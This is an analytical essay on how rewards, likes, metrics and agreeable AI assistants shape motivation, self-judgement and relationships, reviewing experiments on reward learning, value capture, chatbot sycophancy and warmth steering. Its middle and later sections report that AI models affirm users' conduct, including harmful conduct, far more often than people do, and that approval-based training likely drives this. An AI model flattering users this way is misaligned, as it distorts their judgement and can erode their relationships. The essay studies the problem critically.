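In the best-known reward experiment, from 1973, Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett studied nursery school children who liked drawing. They promised some of the children a certificate for drawing, gave others the same certificate as a surprise and gave the rest nothing. One to two weeks later, they put out the drawing materials again during free play and offered no certificates. The children who had been promised a certificate spent about half as much time drawing as the others. The surprise certificate didn't reduce drawing, so the certificate itself was probably not the cause. Lepper and colleagues proposed that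 the children who expected a certificate had come to see drawing as a way to get one.

In 1999 Edward Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan combined 128 experiments on rewards and intrinsic motivation. In many of them, researchers observed what people chose to do once the rewards were gone. Rewards for taking part in an activity reduced how much people freely chose to do it afterwards by d = 0.40, rewards for finishing a task by 0.36 and rewards for doing it well by 0.28. These effects are modest but large enough to matter if they last.

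Positive verbal feedback had the opposite effect, increasing free choice by 0.33 and people's reported interest by 0.31. A compliment can make someone keener on a task without making them better at it, so this result is compatible with Kluger and DeNisi's finding that praise does little for performance. Deci and colleagues also distinguished feedback that confirms people's competence from feedback that pressures them. "You explained the budget clearly" could encourage Ruth, while "Good, you did as you should" might make her feel that she was working for the assistant.

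In 1994, Judy Cameron and David Pierce combined 96 experiments and found that rewards caused no overall loss of intrinsic motivation. They found only a small harm, which occurred when people expected a material reward simply for doing a task. Their dispute with Deci and colleagues was partly about which experiments to combine. Deci's group objected to averaging results from interesting and dull tasks, because people have little intrinsic motivation to lose on a dull task. Both sides agreed that praise tends to increase motivation and that expected material rewards can sometimes reduce it.

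A later criticism is that earlier researchers usually stopped watching people too soon after the rewards ended. Indranil Goswami and Oleg Urminsky (2017) paid people for a task, ended the payments and watched for longer. People did less of the task at first, but they soon returned to their original level or exceeded it. Goswami and Urminsky concluded that people had wanted a break after working hard and had not lost interest.

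Etkin's readers may also have just needed a rest, since they had read more pages than the comparison group before they were free to stop. Two minutes is too short to tell a rest from a lasting loss of interest. Still, tiredness does not easily explain why tracking stopped reducing enjoyment when people heard that reading was useful. Researchers could find out whether the loss of interest lasts by removing the tracker and measuring both enjoyment and free choice several weeks later.

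### Likes as rewards

A like on social media is a form of approval that is easy to give and to count. *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement* (Lindström, Bellander and colleagues, 2021) examined whether people respond to likes as laboratory animals respond to food. The study analysed more than a million posts by over 4,000 people on Instagram and three discussion forums.

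In reward learning, a person compares each reward with what they have come to expect and adjusts the expectation. A common update rule is

R̄ₙₑw = R̄ₒₗd + α(r − R̄ₒₗd)

where R̄ is the average rate of reward the person expects, r is the rate they have just experienced and α, between 0 and 1, is how fast they learn. In words, the new expectation is the old one plus a fraction of the surprise. Suppose Ruth starts posting photographs of her runs and expects 10 likes a day. She gets 30, and her α is 0.2. Her expectation rises to 10 + 0.2 × 20 = 14. If she gets 30 again, it rises to 17.2.

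The rate of likes Ruth expects affects how long she waits before posting again. Hurrying to post takes effort, but each day she waits she misses the likes that another post might have brought. In a simplified model, waiting t days carries a penalty of C/t for hurrying and R̄ × t for missed likes, where C measures how much effort posting takes and R̄ is the number of likes she expects per day. The total penalty is smallest when t = √(C/R̄). If C = 40 and she expects 10 likes a day, she does best to post every two days. If she came to expect 40 likes a day, she would do best to post every day.

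Ruth only has to post a little sooner when doing so has brought her more likes, without calculating any of this. Lindström and colleagues found that people spaced their posts much as this kind of model predicts, taking account of both effort and missed rewards. According to *Social media as a modern-day Skinner Box?*, people posted more often when likes arrived at a high rate, and the model fitted the timing of their posts better than many alternatives did.

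Those data alone could not prove that likes caused the posting, because someone having an exciting month may post more and also get more likes. So Lindström and colleagues ran an experiment in which 176 people used a mock social media site, and it confirmed that likes influenced how people posted.

Under the update rule, the effect should also fade if the likes stop, because Ruth's expectation falls and she posts less. She would then be responding to current rewards, with no lasting change in what she values. But in data from 2,696 Twitter users, a mixture of reward learning and habit explained posting behaviour, and the more often people posted, the more habitual their posting seemed. Likes might therefore start a behaviour that later continues with little reward.

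Under this rule, an assistant that praises everything could lead Ruth to open the app more often even if she ignores what the compliments say. Once she expects warm praise, another compliment is no surprise, so r − R̄ is zero and she learns nothing new from it. But her expected rate of reward is now high, so she seems to miss more reward with every hour away from the assistant. This prediction comes from a model of social media posts, and researchers would have to test it on people who use assistants.

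Likes can also affect what people say. In a 2021 study, William Brady and colleagues used software to identify moral outrage in 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 Twitter users. When users received more likes and shares than usual for an outraged tweet, they were more likely to express outrage later. The effect was small. Twice the usual approval for outrage on one day predicted about 2–3% more outrage on the next day the user tweeted, though such increases could add up over hundreds of posts.

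Brady and colleagues also ran two experiments with 240 people on a simulated social network, where participants again learned to express more outrage when others approved of it. They learned from what others posted as well. According to the British Psychological Society's *"Liking" outraged posts encourages people to express more outrage in the future*, users with politically moderate networks were especially sensitive to likes and shares. In more extreme networks, outrage was already common, so users could see what was normal without needing likes.

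However, an outraged tweet is poor evidence that its author is prone to outrage. *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks* (Brady, Luo and colleagues, 2023) compared how outraged people said they felt when they posted with how outraged readers thought they were. Readers overestimated the outrage, especially if they spent a lot of time learning about politics on social media. Someone may learn that angry words attract attention and use them while feeling only mildly annoyed.

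Misjudging other people's outrage can still do damage. In further experiments, Brady and colleagues found that when people overestimated the outrage of individuals, they also overestimated how outraged the whole group was and how much it accepted hostile language. Users who then imitated that supposed norm would make the network's tone angrier, even if nobody's character had changed at first. To find out whether likes change character, researchers would need to see how the same people handle disagreements at work or at home, where they don't receive likes.

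### Value capture and the case for measures

Etkin studied how a number can reduce enjoyment. Nguyen worries that a number can also change what a person is trying to achieve, which he calls value capture. This can happen without any loss of enjoyment, and the couple who skipped the opera to protect their step counts may have enjoyed all their walking. Nguyen's other examples include likes and retweets, academic citation rates, school rankings and students' average grades. *Value Capture in Philosophy* (Daily Nous, 2026) quotes an interview in which Nguyen says that a person's values may already be rich or still be developing when "the simplified version takes over".

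Nguyen argues that clear measures have an advantage over vague values when we reason privately and when we justify ourselves to others. Ruth can usually answer "Have I run 20 kilometres this week?" more quickly and with more certainty than "Am I looking after myself?" She would also find it easier to tell her trustees that the charity helped 400 people than to explain why it spent three months helping one family properly. Over time she may favour whatever is easiest to count, without deciding that it matters most.

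Nguyen thinks that we lose part of our autonomy in this process. People normally keep working out what their values mean as they live with them. Ruth might discover that she cares about running mainly because it gives her time alone, and then decide to leave her phone at home. If she adopts the app's definition of a good run, she leaves that work to its designers. Nguyen compares this to buying values "off the rack" when they ought to fit a particular person and community.

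In a talk abstract published by Ohio State University, Nguyen notes that outside institutions usually design metrics to suit their own interests, such as easier management. A funder, for example, wants figures it can compare across hundreds of charities. Those figures may work well for comparison and still leave out most of what Ruth's charity does for the people who use it.

However, people often adopt measures knowingly and benefit from them. *Consumer Demand for Personal Quantification* (Pan, Reiff and Etkin, 2024) used surveys, website data and experiments with 8,101 people in total, and found that people preferred to track behaviours that they considered important and could control. This suggests that they often use a tracker to pursue a value they already hold. In two experiments with 331 people, Pettinico and Milne found that data about themselves also made people expect to be more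 motivated to get fit and to reduce their carbon footprint.

Measures can improve a value as well as narrow it. Ruth may sincerely believe she is an attentive friend, which is easy to believe when her idea of attentiveness is vague. If she saw from her call history that she had rung nobody for two months, she would have reason to doubt it. The home energy reports may have worked similarly for people who thought they were careful with electricity until they saw their neighbours' figures.

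These replies show that measurement does not inevitably lead to value capture, but they do not remove the worry. Pettinico and Milne asked about expected motivation, and people may be poor judges of how tracking will affect them. Almost all the students Etkin offered a pedometer accepted it, and they then enjoyed their day's walking less. And if people prefer to track what they care about most, as Pan and colleagues' result suggests, their most important values are the ones they expose to capture.

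The disagreement depends largely on whether people still notice when a measure no longer matches what they value. Etkin's experiments could not test this because they were too short for anyone to forget why they walked. A better experiment would take people who had worn a step counter for a year and offer them a choice between a walk and a swim that they expected to enjoy more but that the counter could not record. If they chose the walk much more often when they were wearing the counter, the step count would have begun to replace their original reasons for walking. Researchers would also need a comparison group that had never worn a counter.

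An assistant could contribute to value capture by giving scores. Ruth might ask it to rate her applications out of ten, start aiming for a nine, and cut an honest paragraph about a failed project because the score goes up without it. Most of its feedback is in words, which are less clear-cut than a number but can cover things a step counter can't measure. If she asks whether she is a good friend, the assistant has to assume some idea of what a good friend is. She can argue with that idea and improve her own, or she can accept it because it came quickly and sounded reasonable. If she just accepts it, she would have handed over the same work that Nguyen describes, even though no score was involved.

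## How constant agreement affects self-judgement and relationships

When Ruth asks the assistant whether she wronged her friend, she may be hoping to hear that she didn't. A sycophantic assistant tells her that her friend overreacted and that Ruth has nothing to apologise for. Ruth may then feel surer of herself and put off ringing her friend. If she gets used to such replies, talking to her sister, who remembers other birthdays, may start to feel like hard work. Researchers have tested these steps in separate experiments, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

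### How often assistants take the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often 11 AI models affirmed what users had done or planned to do. The models included versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The researchers gave them three collections of messages:

- 3,027 requests for personal advice, which Reddit users or professional columnists had already answered.
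- 2,000 posts from Am I the Asshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers judge who was wrong. The researchers chose only posts whose writers the readers had blamed.
- 6,560 statements about potentially harmful conduct, such as lying about having posted some documents.

The models sided with the writer in 51% of the forum quarrels and affirmed 47% of the harmful statements. On the advice requests, Cheng and colleagues report that the models' affirmation rate was 48% above the human rate. They summarise these results as AI affirming users' actions "49% more often than humans".

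The 49% figure is a gap in percentage points, but Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* took it to mean that a model is 49% more likely than a person to affirm the user. A preprint of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, gives the detailed figures. On the advice requests, people affirmed the user in 39.1% of their answers, and the models did so in 77% to 94%, averaging about 87%. The models' average was 48 points higher than the human rate and more than twice as high. If the models had been only 49% more likely than people to affirm users, their rate would have been about 58%.

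The 49 seems to be the average of 48, 51 and 47. It is a rough summary, because only the 48 comes from comparing AI with a human rate that wasn't fixed in advance. The human rate for the forum posts was zero because the researchers chose posts where readers had blamed the writer, and the harmful statements had no human answers for comparison.

These rates also leave out every answer that neither clearly affirmed nor rejected the user's conduct. On the advice requests, such answers made up 69% of the human answers and between 57% and 86% of each model's. When Cheng and colleagues counted all the answers, two small models affirmed users less often than people did, while the other nine still affirmed them more often. On the harmful statements, the models' affirmation rates ranged from 22% for a Qwen model to 71% for DeepSeek. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so current assistants may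 behave differently.

### Certainty and willingness to apologise

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. They preregistered all three, recording their planned analyses before collecting the data.

In the first two experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four quarrels from the Reddit forum. In one quarrel, three weeks after his brother's wife had a miscarriage, a man tells relatives at Christmas that his own wife is pregnant, and his brother's wife finds out. The forum's readers had blamed the writer, but OpenAI's GPT-4o had not. The researchers randomly assigned participants to read either a reply that took the writer's side or one that agreed with the forum.

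In the third experiment, 800 people each discussed a past quarrel of their own with a chatbot over eight rounds. The researchers had instructed some of the chatbots to treat the person's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the others to treat them as the opposite. Both kinds were polite, and neither could suggest an apology unless the participant asked about one. Without this rule, people might have been keener to apologise simply because a chatbot had told them to.

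Afterwards, participants rated on seven-point scales how right they had been and whether they should apologise, do something to make things better and change something about themselves. The researchers averaged the last three ratings into a score for willingness to repair the relationship. The table shows how far the ratings after affirming replies differed from those after disapproving ones.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair |
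| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imagined quarrel, with a warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 (62% higher) | −1.45 (28% lower) |
| Imagined quarrel, with a human or AI label | 801 | +1.53 (43% higher) | −1.03 (21% lower) |
| Own quarrel, in a live chat | 800 | +1.04 (25% higher) | −0.49 (10% lower) |

The percentages are differences in average ratings, not shares of participants who changed their minds. The 25% in the last row, for example, reflects an average rating of about 5.2 after affirmation and 4.2 after disapproval. Judging by the paper's confidence intervals, a single live chat had a moderate effect on how right people thought they were (about d = 0.6) and a small effect on their willingness to repair (about d = 0.26).

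Participants in the imagined quarrels also wrote a letter to the other person. Of those who had read a disapproving reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an affirming one. Writing a letter is closer to real behaviour than giving a rating, but nobody was going to receive these letters. The instructions in the preprint also asked people to explain why they were in the right or in the wrong, which encouraged them to repeat the judgement they had just read.

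Participants preferred the chatbots that agreed with them. In the live chat, they trusted the affirming chatbot more than the disapproving one, rated the quality of its answers 9% higher, and rated their likelihood of using it again for similar questions 13% higher.

### Affirmation or disapproval?

These experiments don't show how much of the difference came from affirmation rather than disapproval. Suppose Ruth would rate herself 4.7 out of 7 for being right without any advice. If an affirming chatbot raised that to 5.2 and a disapproving one lowered it to 4.2, the two would contribute equally. But if she would have given herself 5.2 anyway, all of the difference would come from the disapproval. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral comparison. When they tried neutral replies, people often took them as agreement.

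In other experiments, according to PsyPost, conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while conversations with disagreeable chatbots had the opposite effect.

It is also unclear which group in the live chat judged itself more accurately. The researchers had asked for ambiguous quarrels, in which a reasonable person could side with either party. One of their examples was a partner who felt hurt by a visit to an ex's art show. Some participants who talked to the disapproving chatbot may have ended up too willing to apologise. The imagined quarrels are better evidence that affirmation distorts people's judgement, because the forum's readers had found the writer at fault in them. Those readers are mostly American, though, and might be wrong too.

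### What an affirming reply leaves out

In the live chat, the affirming chatbot mentioned the other person less often than the disapproving one did, and it raised that person's point of view in fewer than 10% of its replies. Cheng and colleagues suggest that such replies focus people's attention on themselves, which makes them less willing to repair a relationship. Kluger and DeNisi similarly theorize that praise can draw people's attention away from a task.

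The suggestion is plausible but untested. A chatbot that has to explain why someone was wrong will naturally talk about the person they hurt, so the disapproving replies also drew attention to the other person. To separate the two, researchers could have a chatbot tell people they were right and then describe how the quarrel might have looked to the other person.

The tone of the reply mattered much less than its content. In the first experiment, half the replies were as warm as a close friend's and half sounded like a machine, but this made no clear difference to people's judgement of themselves or their willingness to apologise. Similarly, in the experiments PsyPost describes, one-sided facts were the main reason attitudes became more extreme and certain, while validation was the main source of people's enjoyment. A kind reply may therefore do little harm to Ruth's judgement if it also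 tells her how the missed birthday might have felt to her friend.

Participants who were told that an AI had written the reply trusted it less than those who were told a person had, but its verdict influenced them about as much. The reply had a stronger effect on people who considered their adviser objective. This is a problem because a sycophantic chatbot can easily seem objective. After the chats, people described the affirming chatbot as fair or unbiased about as often as the disapproving one.

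### A different standard for friends and family

Ruth might decide that she was right about the birthday and otherwise treat her friends as before. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) tested whether sycophantic AI more broadly affects how people see those close to them. They ran five preregistered studies with 3,075 people in the United States. Unlike Cheng and colleagues, they compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one, which offered several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. A second AI model removed any remaining validation from the neutral chatbot's replies.

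In the first study, 228 people reported what kinds of support they wanted when they needed advice. They wanted understanding and care (d = 0.77) and validation (d = 0.64) much more from someone close to them than from an AI. They wanted practical information about equally from both.

In the second study, 391 people discussed a personal situation with one of the two chatbots. The sycophantic chatbot received higher ratings than the neutral one for understanding and care (d = 0.54) and for validation (d = 0.73), but not for information. Understanding, care and validation are the kinds of support that people mainly look for in friends and family.

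The third study asked 592 people to name someone they would normally go to for advice. After talking to a chatbot, they predicted how a conversation with that person would go. Those who had used the sycophantic chatbot expected to need more effort to make the person understand them (d = 0.18). They were also more likely to feel that they had already talked about the matter enough (d = 0.26). The researchers did not check whether these conversations took place or how they went.

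### The three-week trial

The fourth study tested whether such effects appear when people use a chatbot repeatedly. Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, a challenging one that questioned their views, or no chatbot. Over three weeks, people in the chatbot groups had 12 conversations about personal matters. The suggested topics involved questionable decisions, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, because agreement could do the most harm there. The chatbots did not remember earlier conversations.

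The table compares the sycophantic group with the neutral group. A negative d means a lower score in the sycophantic group.

| Outcome | d | Is chance a plausible explanation? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inclination to ask the AI for advice, relative to close friends and family | 0.19 | Unlikely |
| Satisfaction with real social interactions | −0.20 | Unlikely |
| Time spent with other people | −0.03 | Yes |
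| Feeling understood by other people | −0.08 | Yes |
| Intellectual humility (readiness to accept that one may be wrong) | 0.01 | Yes |
| Rating oneself above the average person | 0.06 | Yes |
| Rating oneself above the people in one's own life | 0.11 | Yes, though less easily |

People in every group may still have preferred friends and family for advice, but the sycophantic group rated the AI 0.37 points closer to them on a seven-point scale than the neutral group did. This difference appeared early in the trial and lasted throughout. In the trial described earlier, Shi and colleagues found a similar shift towards AI among people who discussed personal topics with ChatGPT.

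Average satisfaction with real social interactions was 5.51 out of 7 in the sycophantic group and 5.70 in the neutral group. A randomly chosen person from the neutral group would be more satisfied than one from the sycophantic group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference between the groups. Ibrahim and colleagues had listed satisfaction in advance as an exploratory measure, so this result needs confirmation more than their main ones do.

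The researchers propose that people were less satisfied because the chatbot made them feel almost as well understood as their friends did. In the neutral group, people felt better understood by other people than by the AI, by 0.56 points. In the sycophantic group, the difference was only 0.13. Statistically, this narrower gap accounted for 41% of the effect on satisfaction. But the researchers could not control how understood people felt, only which chatbot they used. Someone who had a disappointing month with friends might report both a narrower gap and lower satisfaction with either chatbot.

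Such percentages can overlap, so we can't always treat them as separate causes. In similar calculations for the preference for AI advice, feeling understood by the AI accounted for 59% of the effect, the helpfulness of the conversations for 48% and good mood for 34%, which adds up to 141%.

### What did not change

People who used sycophantic AI spent about as much time with other people, and felt about as well understood by them, as the neutral group did. They did not become less humble or clearly more inclined to rate themselves above others. PsyPost, by contrast, reports that sycophantic chatbots made people more likely to consider themselves better than average on several desirable traits. That boost may be short-lived, or it may depend on the topic, such as whether people are debating their opinions or talking about their sleep.

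After their conversations, people who used the sycophantic chatbot were also no more certain of their views than those who used the neutral one, although they were more certain than those who used the challenging one. This suggests that disagreement may have caused much of the difference in Cheng and colleagues' experiments.

In an additional study by Ibrahim and colleagues, 1,099 people discussed a conflict with a chatbot. Compared with the neutral chatbot, the sycophantic one did not make them blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. This is compatible with the finding that people became surer they were right, because Ruth can decide that she did nothing wrong without deciding that her friend did. The result does count against the idea that people become less satisfied with their friends because one affirming conversation persuades them that their friends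 behave badly. Several weeks of conversations about the same friend might still persuade them.

The paper's main results compare the chatbot groups only with one another, so they don't show whether affirmation makes people less satisfied than they would be without a chatbot. People without a chatbot filled in surveys only at the start and end of the trial, while the researchers tracked satisfaction during it. The gap between 5.51 and 5.70 is between two groups of AI users. Sycophantic AI may have lowered satisfaction, but neutral AI may also have raised it, for instance by helping people see a friend's side of things.

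### Which chatbot people choose

In the fifth study, 500 people had a short conversation with each of the three chatbots, without knowing which was which, and then chose the one they would most like to continue talking to. Most (54.6%) chose the sycophantic chatbot, compared with the roughly 33% expected from random choices. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. Those who preferred the challenging chatbot more often praised its objectivity.

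Braden Hall and William Hart (2026) had 438 people each discuss a relationship problem with an agreeing chatbot, a challenging one or a popular model with its default settings. Lee (2026) reports in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, a Korean article about the experiment, that people liked the agreeing chatbot more, enjoyed talking to it more and were keener to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more. They also wrote longer replies and developed their thoughts further.

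The default chatbot had much the same effects as the agreeing one. This fits a check that Cheng and colleagues made on their own experiment. They gave the participants' conversations to GPT-4o and GPT-5 without telling them to agree, and both models affirmed the participants as often as the sycophantic chatbot had, or nearly so. Training on users' approval is one likely reason the models affirmed them so often.

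Hall and Hart conclude that people's wish for validation helps to make AI agreeable. However, as Lee points out, they measured how much people felt they had learned and how much they wrote, which doesn't show that anyone made a better decision. A long reply to a challenging chatbot might contain careful thought or just self-defence. Each person also had only one conversation, and people might come to value a challenging chatbot more after seeing its advice work.

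### When affirmation helps

Affirmation is sometimes correct. If Ruth had forgotten the birthday because she was in hospital, the assistant would be right to tell her that she had done nothing shameful. People who habitually blame themselves may already apologise too much, so a measure that counts every extra apology as an improvement would be misleading. Cheng and colleagues accept that affirmation is not always harmful when people ask for general advice.

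What the reply affirms also matters. A mental health specialist told TechRadar that validation can help people accept their experiences and acknowledge their pain, but becomes dangerous when it enables harmful behaviour. An assistant that tells Ruth "It hurts when a friend stops answering" acknowledges her feelings and leaves open who was at fault, but one that tells her "You were right not to apologise" is judging a quarrel after hearing only one side.

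Affirmation from other people often does lasting good. Ibrahim and colleagues cite research linking feeling understood by others to closer relationships and greater intellectual humility, perhaps because people who feel secure find it easier to admit mistakes. Over three weeks in their trial, people felt increasingly understood by the sycophantic chatbot and felt better after talking to it, but they didn't become more intellectually humble or feel better understood by other people. They also ended up no happier overall than people who used the other chatbots.

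### Has anyone's character changed?

In Michigan Public's *Sycophantic AI flatters and suggests you are not to blame* (2026), Cheng says that people who had talked to the affirming AI "became more self-centered". In her experiments, people rated how right they had been in one quarrel and how willing they were to repair it, minutes after discussing it with a chatbot. Those ratings don't show a change of character, because someone who is stubborn about one argument may be generous in the next.

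The effects clearly pass one of the four tests for a changed disposition, because both research teams compared randomly assigned groups. But the comparison groups used a different chatbot, so the studies do not show how participants would have developed without a chatbot.

No study shows that the effects of constant agreement last after people stop using a chatbot. Cheng and colleagues questioned people right after the conversation and then told them that the chatbot's stance was part of the experiment, which may well have undone its influence. Ibrahim and colleagues followed people for three weeks, but those people were still using the chatbot.

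The evidence is mixed on whether the effects carry over to new situations. Cheng and colleagues asked only about the quarrel that the chatbot had commented on. Ibrahim and colleagues found lower satisfaction with social interactions in general, which is the best sign so far of a wider change. But people did not become less humble, and humility is closer than satisfaction to what we usually mean by character.

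People in the fifth study freely chose the sycophantic chatbot, but this shows what they liked after a few minutes, not whether the chatbot had changed what they wanted. The time people spent with others hardly differed between the groups, which is more informative because they arranged that time themselves in their ordinary lives.

A sycophantic assistant can change how people judge a particular quarrel, and it can probably make them somewhat more inclined to bring the next one to an AI. Either effect could matter if someone acts on it, even if their character doesn't change. Lee cites a South Korean government survey of 1,019 people who had recently used generative AI, 449 of whom had used it for mental health or counselling. Of those 449, 17.8% said they had followed its advice in a major decision, such as leaving a job or a partner. The survey did not cover whether the AI had simply agreed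 with them.

Ibrahim and colleagues argue that even small effects matter when hundreds of millions of people use these systems. Their argument is reasonable, but it depends on what happens after the third week. People might get used to constant agreement and stop noticing it, or they might slowly lose patience with friends who ask awkward questions. So far, the participants still saw their friends as often as the neutral group did, so those friends had many chances to disagree with them.

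## How regular use changes reliance and social habits

Ruth may keep opening the assistant every evening after she has stopped enjoying its replies. Psychologists distinguish *liking* an experience, which is the pleasure it gives, from *wanting* it, which is the drive to seek or continue it. People mostly want what they enjoy, but in gambling or drug addiction, a person can want the next bet or dose more and more while enjoying it less. Heavy phone use may be a milder case, in which the main harm is that it replaces sleep, exercise or company.

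To find out whether people come to want an assistant they no longer much enjoy, researchers have to follow the same people for weeks and measure both liking and wanting.

### Warmth in measured doses

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), did this with a chatbot whose warmth they could turn up or down. Written instructions such as "be friendly" are too crude for this, and users can undo them by asking for a different tone. The researchers used a *steering vector* instead. A language model processes text in layers and represents it at each layer as long lists of numbers. From thousands of pairs of replies, one seeking a relationship with the user and one keeping its distance, the researchers computed a list of numbers that makes the first kind of reply more likely when they add it at one layer.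 If a stands for the model's own numbers and v for the steering vector, the steered model works with

a + λv

where λ is the dose. At λ = 0 the model behaves as usual. At λ = 1 it jokes, talks about feelings and experiences of its own, and shows an interest in the user's friendship. At λ = −1 it is formal and cold.

In a pilot with 297 people, the chatbot seemed steadily warmer as λ rose and stayed almost as coherent. But raising λ also made the model agree with people more. In automated tests, its sycophancy score rose from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = 1.5. The trials used a narrower range, from −1 to 1, but people with the warm versions probably still got more agreement as well as more warmth.

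For the main trial, 2,028 UK adults signed up to talk to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Each person was randomly assigned one of five doses, a topic (personal matters or British politics), and a chatbot with or without memory of earlier conversations. Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered further questions a month later.

### A month with a warm chatbot

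The table compares the warm versions (λ above 0) with the cold ones (λ below 0). All the ratings ran from 0 to 100.

| Rating | Warm minus cold, in points | Over the month |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 | Advantage fell from 11 to 4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (could be chance) | No clear change in the difference |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 | Rose, and faster with warm versions |
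| Feeling understood by the chatbot | +10.3 | Fell, and faster with warm versions |
| Seeing it as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 | No clear change |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Compared at the start and end only |

The warm versions' advantage in engagement shrank from 11 points in the first conversation to 4 in the twentieth. With each conversation, people found the warm versions 0.17 points less engaging and the cold versions 0.19 points more engaging, so the gap narrowed by 0.36 points. A developer who collected ratings only after the first conversation would have overestimated the lasting advantage of warmth almost threefold.

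People with warm versions felt sadder when the week's conversations ended. Kirk and colleagues call this *separation distress* and treat it as a sign of wanting. It rose by about 2 points a week across all versions, but mostly in the last week, when everyone was about to lose the chatbot. Some of the rise may be ordinary sadness about that loss, rather than a desire that had been building all month. Such sadness would not explain the 6-point gap between warm and cold versions, since both groups were about to lose the chatbot.

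The researchers also looked for signs of wanting in participants' behavior. At the end, they told participants that the servers would shut down and let them choose between saying goodbye to the chatbot and leaving at once. Pay was fixed, so the time spent on a goodbye was unpaid, but 44% still chose to say one. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high after a month of conversations as after a single conversation. People said goodbye most often to moderately warm versions, but they also said goodbye to the coldest version often enough that the warm and cold groups did not clearly differ on average.

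Kirk and colleagues tested whether liking and wanting diverged in individuals by sorting participants according to whether each rose or fell. In 23% of participants, liking fell while sadness at parting rose, a pattern the researchers describe as a signal of dependency. The pattern was roughly 4 percentage points more common among people given a warm version than among those given a cold one. It was roughly 9 points more common among people who discussed personal matters with a warm version than among those who discussed politics with a cold one. "Dependency" is a strong label for what the researchers measured, because the main classification ignored the size of each trend, so a person whose liking fell by only one point could count.

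Warm conversations made people feel a little better straight afterwards, but this benefit shrank over the month. The trial found no clear improvement in health or loneliness that would make it reasonable to want more such conversations. Scores for depression, anxiety and general wellbeing differed by 0.00 standard deviations between the warm and cold versions, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05. The difference for loneliness and social connection was 0.04, which could be chance. The intervals were narrow enough that the trial would probably have detected even a modest benefit.

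The topic of conversation affected reliance more than the chatbot's warmth did. The reliance score measured whether people wished they could discuss problems with the chatbot between sessions and whether they had used its information or advice. Warm versions raised this score by 2.7 points, and personal topics raised it by 8.6. The gap between personal and political topics widened from about 7 points in the first week to 10 in the fourth. People who discussed personal matters ended the month in very slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics. Whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations made little difference to most results.

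Comparing the single-session study with the four-week trial helps to show which effects need repetition. One conversation with a warm version of the chatbot did not clearly change people's interest in AI companionship a month later, whereas a month of conversations did. Recent contact could explain part of this difference, because people in the four-week trial reported their interest just after their last conversation, while those in the single-session study had not used the chatbot for a month. The researchers also did not randomly assign people to the two studies, though they recruited both groups from the same pool.

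### The dose-response curve

A *dose-response curve* shows how an outcome changes as the dose increases. With some treatments, each extra unit adds to the effect. With the steered chatbot, engagement, attachment, its resemblance to a friend and interest in future companionship all peaked at λ = 0.5 and were lower at λ = 1. Kirk and colleagues described such results with curves of the form

Y = b₀ + b₁λ + b₂λ² + b₃λ³

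where Y is the rating and the b's are numbers that they estimated from the data. For engagement and attachment, b₁ was positive and the next two were negative. Suppose b₁ = 4, b₂ = −1 and b₃ = −4 (invented values). Compared with the unsteered model, the rating would be 1.25 points higher at λ = 0.5 and 1 point lower at λ = 1. The squared and cubed terms matter little at small doses but overtake the first term at large ones.

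The researchers suggest that people recoil when a machine shows too much emotion or claims to have lived a life, so a developer who kept adding warmth would eventually put users off. But tuning an assistant for the best ratings would lead a developer to stop near the peak in ratings, where attachment was also strongest. When the researchers scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 on the same scale, the typical 2025 model scored about 0.28, between the unsteered chatbot and the peak.

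The warm group's averages in the table above probably understate the effects of a moderately warm assistant, because the group combines people at the peak of the curve with people at λ = 1, where the effects were weaker.

### Why feeling understood fell in one trial and rose in another

In the three-week sycophancy trial described earlier, Ibrahim and colleagues found that people felt more understood by the chatbot as the weeks went by, with the fastest rise for the sycophantic version. In the four-week trial, that feeling fell by an average of 1.7 points a week. In both trials, though, people felt more understood by a warm or agreeable chatbot than by a cold or neutral one.

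Memory is unlikely to explain why the feeling grew, because the chatbot in the sycophancy trial stored nothing between conversations. Agreement cannot be the whole explanation either, because the feeling also grew with the neutral chatbot, though more slowly.

The difference may come partly from how the studies questioned people. Ibrahim and colleagues asked after every conversation, while Kirk and colleagues asked once a week and combined the answer with ratings of how connected people felt and how aware the chatbot seemed of their thoughts. Ruth could feel understood in each conversation and still decide at the end of the week that she didn't feel connected.

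The conversations differed as well. People in the sycophancy trial talked to GPT-4o four times a week, always about a personal dilemma they chose from a list. In the other trial, everyone talked to the smaller Llama model every weekday, and half of them had to discuss politics with the chatbot arguing for one side. That routine might feel repetitive sooner. Nobody has tested these explanations against one another, which would require asking both sets of questions in the same trial. Until someone does, neither trend can reliably predict how using an assistant for a year would affect people.

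### Two weeks without AI

Both trials gave people a chatbot and observed what changed. This works less well for people who already use an assistant every day, because a few extra conversations add little to their routine. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) took the assistants away instead. They recruited 625 regular ChatGPT users in the United States who were willing to give up AI for $40 a week, and randomly assigned them to do so for either one day or fourteen days. A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device.

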